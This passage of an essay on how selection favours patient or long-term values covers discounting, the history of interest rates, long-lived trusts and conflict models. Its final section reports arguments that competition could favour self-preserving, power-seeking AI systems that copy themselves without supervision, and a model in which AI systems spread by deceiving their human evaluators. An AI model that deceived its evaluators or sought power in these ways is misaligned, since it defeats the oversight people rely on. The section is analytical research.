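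Values that require early spending are also hard to combine with waiting. Someone who wants to pay for poetry can do so in 500 years, but someone who wants to help people alive today cannot. Even so, such a person can keep pace with a rival if the spending doesn't rise with their wealth. Suppose wealth grows by 3% a year before spending, and a rival spends nothing:

- An agent who gives away 1% of their current wealth every year grows at 2%, so their wealth falls towards zero as a share of the rival's.
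- An agent who gives away a fixed sum every year, equal to 1% of their starting wealth, eventually has two-thirds as much as the rival and stays at that level. The commitment costs them as much as giving away a third of their wealth at the start.

The cost of keeping a fixed number of people safe and healthy doesn't grow with an agent's wealth, so an agent that starts out rich enough can protect them and still survive.

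### When the means of expansion matter

One idea is that agents can colonise first and pursue their values later. Jim Buhler calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument" in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. In a later essay, he argues that this argument works poorly for agents who want to prevent suffering. Suppose two groups both value happiness, but only one minds causing suffering. The group that minds has to spend time and resources on caution, while the other can expand as fast as possible.

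The cautious group could put off deciding how to create happy minds, but Buhler doubts it could delay its precautions. It would have to work out how to avoid terrible wars before it met other civilisations. It might also have to prevent suffering in the software that runs the colonisation. The group would have more to lose if its values changed or someone tampered with them, so it would need to guard against this from the start. Its members could join the faster group and argue for restraint, but that group would tend to exclude anyone who slowed it down.

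How much caution delays a group depends on how often the group has to repeat it. Ten years of research before the first launch would delay the group by ten years in total. But if its probes travel between stars 10 light-years apart and spend an extra day at each one checking that nothing on board is suffering, they would be 2.7 million years behind after 10 billion light-years. If they could cover the same distance in ten long jumps, stopping for a day after each, they would be only ten days behind.

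Readers raised several objections to Buhler's argument. One said that civilisations that refuse to create minds that suffer will lose if that is the only way to reach advanced technology, but if there are other ways, they can use those. A second cited the physicist David Deutsch's view that knowledge keeps growing only in societies that tolerate criticism and correct their mistakes. Such societies might also make moral progress, so concern about suffering could go together with rapid growth. A third argued that morality helps people cooperate, which has helped humans dominate other species. Others replied that people can cooperate within a group and still be cruel to outsiders, as in factory farming.

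Restraint can even be necessary for survival. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model AI agents that reproduce by copying. In some generations only copies that complete a task reproduce, and in others only copies that follow a rule of conduct do, with the same condition applying to every copy. Suppose two lineages start at equal size, and in each generation every member of the first pursues the task, while a fifth of the second follows the rule instead. While only copies that complete the task reproduce, the second lineage shrinks by 20% per generation relative to the first, and after ten generations it is 11% as large. But the first time only copies that follow the rule reproduce, the first lineage dies out and the second survives.

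If conduct brings the reward in 20% of generations, this four-fifths to one-fifth split gives the fastest long-run growth, for the same reason that Kelly's gambler divides money in proportion to the outcomes' probabilities. The result depends on someone or something punishing bad conduct. Colonists at an empty frontier might never face such punishment, and restraint would then only slow them down.

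### Values that change during the wait

An agent that accumulates resources for thousands of years must still have the same goal when it is time to spend them. Brennan and colleagues also study how later experience can undo a rule that an agent has learned. Their learner chooses each action roughly in proportion to how often that action has been rewarded. If it starts with no preference and people reward it 100 times for following a rule, it then breaks the rule about 1% of the time. If it later moves to an environment that rewards only completing tasks, it breaks the rule 20% of the time after 25 rewards and half the time after 100.

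If people had rewarded the agent 1,000 times for following the rule, it would take 1,000 task rewards to reach that halfway point. A learner that remembered only its last 50 experiences would reach it after 25 task rewards. A built-in prohibition would not wear away, but the agent could not correct it if it were mistaken. A long period of accumulation might similarly weaken an organisation's commitment to its goal, because it rewards managers for growth and gives them no practice in pursuing the goal that growth is meant to serve.

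Wei Dai raised a related objection in 2013. He pointed out that Christiano assumed people would soon build planners with stable values, that those values would still be altruistic, and that the planners could survive against other kinds of rivals. Dai suspected that such planners might be too inefficient to compete. Christiano replied that a rival that cannot reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, for example by killing everyone else. He put people's chance of managing the transition to machine intelligence without losing their values at between 50% and 90%.

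The difficulty of trusting others with wealth may already discourage long-term saving. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why nations, religions and other groups do not save more, since financial returns have long exceeded growth rates and saving would let them buy influence over the future cheaply. He suggests they have learned not to rely on people's long-term plans or build up assets that people could steal. Instead, they have put their efforts into winning converts, having children and fighting wars, whose gains are harder for their agents to steal or mismanage.

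Some values are less vulnerable to change because the people who hold them want to leave decisions to later generations. Christiano gives the example of a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the distant future, who would have had no clear way to secure them. A noble who thought later generations would be wiser and should get what they wanted would only have needed civilisation to avoid doing anything rash.

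## How fast does selection work, and what has held it back?

An investor who reinvests everything gains a larger share of the world's wealth whenever their return on capital exceeds the growth rate of total wealth. Suppose someone owned a hundred-billionth of the world's wealth in 1300, less than a hundredth of an average person's share, and their successors reinvested every penny at an average return of 5% a year while everyone else's wealth grew by 1% a year. By 2000, the successors would have owned about 87% of the world's wealth, a share no fund has come close to.

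Hanson raises this puzzle in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* when he asks why nations and religions do not save more. If investors with long horizons win, their saving should have pushed returns down towards the growth rate, at which point reinvesting everything no longer increases an investor's share of wealth. Part of the remaining gap between returns and growth is a reward for bearing risk, but Hanson thinks the gap is perhaps the strongest evidence that people and institutions neglect the distant future. Selection may be slow, or something may keep interrupting it.

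### How long a mistake lasts

Selection against small errors is slow. When Yan calibrated his model of a growing economy, he found that selection against mistaken investors was "excessively slow". The survival index shows why. Suppose two traders have the same preferences, the yearly volatility of output is 3%, and one trader overestimates growth by 0.3 percentage points. With logarithmic utility, this trader's share of consumption typically takes about 440 years to fall from 50% to 10%. If both traders have a relative risk aversion of 3, it takes about 1,300 years. If, instead of this error, the trader has a discount rate one percentage point higher than the other's, the same fall takes 220 years with logarithmic utility.

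A trader with mistaken beliefs loses wealth slowly because evidence against those beliefs builds up slowly. When traders have logarithmic utility, their shares of wealth follow Bayes's rule, so a trader with a false theory takes as long to become poor as a statistician would take to reject the theory. For example, average growth of 2.3% is hard to distinguish from 2% when the yearly figure usually varies by 3 points.

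People who bet on many things at once can lose much faster, because each bet provides separate evidence. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, find that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. With logarithmic utility, losing that much would take 24 independent errors, each as costly as the one above.

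The speed of selection depends more on the number of bets than on the number of years. Easley and colleagues note that only long-term survival matters when trade is very frequent, but that when it is less frequent, a slightly mistaken trader may keep a significant share for some time. If two equally patient traders have logarithmic utility, and one has accurate beliefs while the other thinks a fair coin lands heads 51% of the time, the mistaken trader's wealth takes about 11,500 tosses to fall by 90% relative to the other's. That would take about 11,500 years at one toss a year, but about 16 months at one an hour.

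Fast selection can favour traders whose beliefs are wrong. In *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Agents and Long-Run Risk* (Pohl, Schmedders and Wilms, 2018), traders disagree about how long changes in economic growth last. Those who think the changes fade sooner come to dominate "rather quickly", even if they are wrong. Their dominance pushes the extra return that stocks pay over safe assets below its level in real markets. Either this selection is not yet complete in those markets, or the model leaves out something that stops it.

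### Seven centuries of falling interest rates

Long records of interest rates may be evidence of selection for patience. Stefanski and Trew (2022), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, cite estimates that the global real interest rate fell from 11–12% in the fourteenth century to 2–3% today. The real return on English land fell from about 10% in the thirteenth century to 1–2%. With optimal saving and logarithmic utility, the interest rate equals the growth rate of consumption plus the discount rate.

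Growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have pushed interest rates up. Life expectancy did not start to rise until the nineteenth century, so longer lives could not have encouraged people to save more before then. Stefanski and Trew conclude that the average discount rate must have fallen, and argue that this was because patient people had more children, who inherited their patience.

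Some evidence supports each step. Patience varies between people, and studies in Denmark and Bangladesh find that more patient parents tend to have more patient children. In Bangladesh, more patient fathers have more children in the household. Stefanski and Trew find a similar relationship in German survey data, after controlling for age, income and other variables.

In their model, parents care about their own consumption, the size of their family and how well off their children will be. Children are partly a form of saving, so patient parents have more of them. Each family line, or dynasty, has a fixed discount factor, β, for a generation of 25 years. From one generation to the next, the population of dynasty i relative to dynasty j is multiplied by

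β_i/β_j

A dynasty with a discount rate of 5% a year gains about 28% per generation on one with a rate of 6%. Over the 28 generations from 1300 to 2000, its size relative to the other's grows about 1,100-fold. Consumption shifts toward the more patient one at the same rate, and the most patient dynasty eventually has almost everything, as Ramsey conjectured.

Nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew start from the year 2000 and use the formula to work backwards. They choose a distribution of patience for 2000 that matches the spread found in Danish experiments and a global survey, as well as the average return on shares. In the basic model, the average generational discount factor rises from 0.04 in 1300 to 0.21 in 2000, which means the discount rate falls from about 13% a year to about 6%.

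They measure the effect of selection by comparing this model with one that has a single dynasty and so no selection. They repeat the comparison with two fuller models that match the historical growth of population and income. Selection lowers the interest rate by 6.6 to 7.7 percentage points between 1325 and 2000, while the actual rate fell by 6.8 points. But the 6.8-point figure depends heavily on the rates in just those two years. A trend line through the whole period falls by 10.9 points, and selection explains 6.4 to 7.3 points of that fall, or about 60% to 67%. In one of the fuller models, the interest rate rises by more than two points if there is no selection.

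The models also fit some facts that Stefanski and Trew did not use to calibrate them. Britain's investment rate rose over the seven centuries, and one of the fuller models matches this rise well until about 1800. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer fathers left more surviving children, and the basic model roughly matches this relationship for bequests up to five times the median.

The backward reconstruction is the weakest part of the argument. Over 28 generations, a dynasty with a generational discount factor of 0.05 shrinks 10²⁸-fold relative to one with a discount factor of 0.5, so even a type that was very common in 1300 could have left no trace in modern surveys. Stefanski and Trew make up for the missing evidence by assuming that patience follows a particular family of bell-shaped curves.

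Their formulas also break down further into the past, because the average discount factor in the basic model reaches zero in about 1200. Selection this strong must therefore have started shortly before the period they study. The model does not explain why it started then, or why people were still so impatient in 1300 after thousands of generations of natural selection. The biological theories described earlier mostly predict discount rates of 2% to 5%, far below 13%.

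Another difficulty is that the main results assume children are exactly as patient as their parents. Stefanski and Trew argue that random differences would speed up selection, because children who happen to be more patient than their parents would start family lines that grow. But children's traits often fall between their parents' level and the population average. If children inherited half of their parents' difference from the average, average patience would rise only half as fast for the same spread of patience. Stefanski and Trew think this pull towards the average would have to be very strong to cancel out selection, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

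The link between patience and fertility may not hold everywhere either. In the Chilean study described earlier, women of higher socioeconomic status had fewer children. Stefanski and Trew reply that extra income seems to lead people to have more children, citing studies of unexpected gains from North Sea oil and American fracking. Their work shows that selection could change interest rates within centuries if children closely resemble their parents, but it doesn't show that selection caused most of the historical decline in rates.

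Even in this model, selection is far from finished. The same formulas give an average annual discount rate of about 4% in the year 3700.

### Heirs, thieves and courts

A fortune can grow for centuries only if someone keeps it intact. Hanson mentions the familiar pattern in which families go from rags to riches and back in three generations because people who learn to build wealth do not pass the habit on to their grandchildren.

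Suppose heirs squander half of all large fortunes in every 30-year generation and reinvest all the returns on the rest. This reduces the growth of these fortunes as a group by 2.3 percentage points a year. If returns exceed the growth rate of total wealth by only 2 points, the group's share of total wealth falls, even though half of the heirs in each generation reinvest everything.

A trust can restrain the heirs only if courts enforce its terms. In *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that many people would gladly set up trusts that accumulate for centuries and then pay distant descendants to remember the founder's name or pray to the founder's gods. He expects such trusts would come to dominate the world economy if nobody stole from them, but notes that societies refuse to enforce many such long-term deals.

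With a 1% chance of confiscation each year, a trust has only a 0.7% chance of lasting 500 years. But if many trusts face this risk independently, their combined wealth grows only about one percentage point a year more slowly than it would without confiscation. They could still increase their share of total wealth if their returns exceeded its growth rate by 2 points. To hold them back, confiscation would have to be more frequent, or a war or revolution would have to strike most of them at once.

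Hanson wondered how long it would take funds as large as those of the investors Warren Buffett and Bill Gross to dominate prices. If a fund started with one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth and grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it would own half of that wealth after about 460 years. It would take longer in practice because the fund's own saving would push down returns as it grew.

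Hanson notes that large financial markets have existed for at least a century, but he thinks the best strategies need far longer than that to take over. He quotes the economist John Cochrane, who finds that markets absorb new information quickly, but that changes in the overall price of stocks or houses mostly reflect changes in how investors discount the future and do little to predict later payouts. We would expect roughly this pattern if selection has had time to correct only some mistakes. A trader can profit within days from a price difference between two similar assets, but may have to wait decades to profit when the whole market is priced too low.

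### Will organisations learn to take a long view?

Short lives and careless heirs should matter less to nations and religions, which can last for many centuries. Hanson considers three explanations for why they save so little:

- **Genes still control culture.** People still apply the one-half discount per generation that comes from sexual reproduction, which Hanson thinks is close to actual financial returns.
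- **People reason badly about the distant future.** Groups have therefore learned to distrust long-term plans and large reserves.
- **Cultures learn slowly.** They have found ways to pursue a few long-term aims, such as winning converts, but no general method for making and carrying out long-term plans.

Hanson favours the last of these. The genetic explanation relies on the calculation by Rogers that Robson and Szentes criticised, so the match with financial returns could be a coincidence. The other two explanations fit Hanson's evidence about very large projects. About 8% of the world's output goes to projects that cost over $1 billion each, and they typically finish late, go over budget and deliver less than promised. Competition should eventually produce organisations that plan well over long periods if cultures are still learning, but it may never do so if these failures reflect a permanent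 limit on human reasoning.

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson points out that planning horizons have already lengthened. Foragers planned little further ahead than a hunt. Farmers learned to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Modern organisations can carry out modest plans over a few years, but usually fail at much longer ones.

He thinks poor incentives may be a major obstacle. A failed five-year plan can wreck a planner's career, but someone who writes a bad fifty-year plan may still have a long and comfortable career. One remedy he suggests is prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen and lose money if they are wrong. Another is to free some organisations from close human control and let them compete. He admits some unease about creating powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of people alive at the time.

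Any nation, firm or family that learned to plan further ahead would gain an advantage over the others, so progress could happen without a worldwide agreement, and only such an agreement could prevent it. In *Dreamtime Finance*, Hanson predicts that either the world will coordinate to block funds that reinvest most of their gains and roughly follow the Kelly rule, or such funds will eventually dominate financial prices. If they do, he expects interest rates to fall sharply and huge booms and crashes to end. He doubts that a large, decentralised world could keep blocking them.

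The prediction has no date, so it will be hard to disprove. The long fall in interest rates is consistent with it, but Stefanski and Trew attribute the fall to family size, not to funds that accumulate for centuries.

### When impatience protects people from threats

Most of the obstacles discussed so far only slow selection for patience. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, show that conflict can reverse it, because people who care about the future are easier to threaten with future punishment.

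In their model, farmers and sheriffs meet at random, and each starts a round with one bushel of wheat. Farmers can plant some of their wheat to grow more. A sheriff who meets a farmer can spend wheat to gain the means to punish him, then demand a payment. The farmer also gains something from the meeting, as a peasant might from a landlord's protection. If the farmer refuses to pay, the sheriff punishes him after the harvest.

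An impatient farmer cares less about this delayed punishment and will accept it rather than pay a large sum. Sheriffs can see how patient each farmer is, so they demand less from the impatient ones and spend less on threatening them.

Suppose planting k bushels yields √k bushels, and a sheriff who uses k bushels can destroy 1.5√k bushels. Meeting a sheriff adds one bushel to the farmer's harvest. Sheriffs are fully patient, with a discount factor of 1. The results for two farmers are as follows.

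| Farmer's discount factor | Net gain from planting | Payment to a sheriff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 bushels | 1.13 bushels |
| 0.5 | 0.19 bushels | 0.28 bushels |

The impatient farmer plants too little and loses 0.06 bushels in every round, but saves 0.84 bushels in each round with a sheriff. If reproductive success depends on total wheat consumed, impatient farmers do better when sheriffs make up more than about 7% of the population.

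Selection also changes the number of sheriffs. With these figures, and if every degree of patience is possible, the population settles at about 9% sheriffs and the farmers' discount factor at about 0.72. If punishment becomes more destructive, farmers evolve to be less patient. Sheriffs always evolve towards full patience, because they must invest now to collect payments later.

This is the opposite of what would be best for the population as a whole. Patient farmers produce the most wheat, and the wheat sheriffs spend on threats is wasted. The most productive society would therefore have fully patient farmers, and sheriffs too impatient to invest in punishment.

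The result holds only if sheriffs know how patient each farmer is. If they could not tell, they would demand the same from everyone, and impatient farmers would lose out because they would plant too little and still have to hand over as much as the others. Levine and colleagues suggest that, if patience is inherited, sheriffs could learn something about a farmer's patience from how the farmer's parents behaved.

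They mention a similar advantage in a model of how the oil-exporting countries of OPEC divide their profits. Less patient members need a larger share to keep to the agreement, so impatience gives them bargaining power. The farmers and sheriffs are only an example, and Levine and colleagues do not estimate how often our ancestors faced such threats. But the same weakness could affect a trust that publicly plans to last for centuries, since it would have a strong reason to pay anyone who could credibly threaten its future.

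### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will also act on AI systems. These systems vary, developers copy and build on some more than others, and new systems resemble earlier ones, which meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Because selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he expects competition to favour AI systems that protect themselves and seek power.

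Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits win. Dog breeding meets them too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Developers similarly choose which AI systems to copy, change and release. They can also redesign a system completely or borrow ideas from a competitor, whereas natural selection in living things mostly works through small inherited changes.

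Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can be dangerous even under human control. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power, selection could favour selfish systems and gravely endanger human societies.

They also consider whether AI systems could survive selection by hiding selfish aims from developers. They object that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception would not explain how selection made it selfish. But *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that deception could spread even if no system started out selfish. In its model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive.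 If people's ratings reward both real ability and success at fooling the evaluators, selection favours both.

Harris finds that a system's long-run success depends on the whole line of its descendants. It is measured by multiplying the average success of the descendants in each generation, much as in the earlier formula for shared risks. Suppose two systems start with equal resources. One quadruples its resources but designs successors that only maintain them, while the other maintains its resources but designs successors that double them every generation. By the fourth generation, the second line has twice the first's resources.

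In the model, AI systems do not necessarily become better at winning resources, because each could design a worse successor. Harris proves that their success approaches the highest level they can reach if that level is finite and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a lasting copy of itself. To reduce the risk of selecting for deception, Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks rather than by human judgement. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and does not let them change how they design successors in response to what people do.
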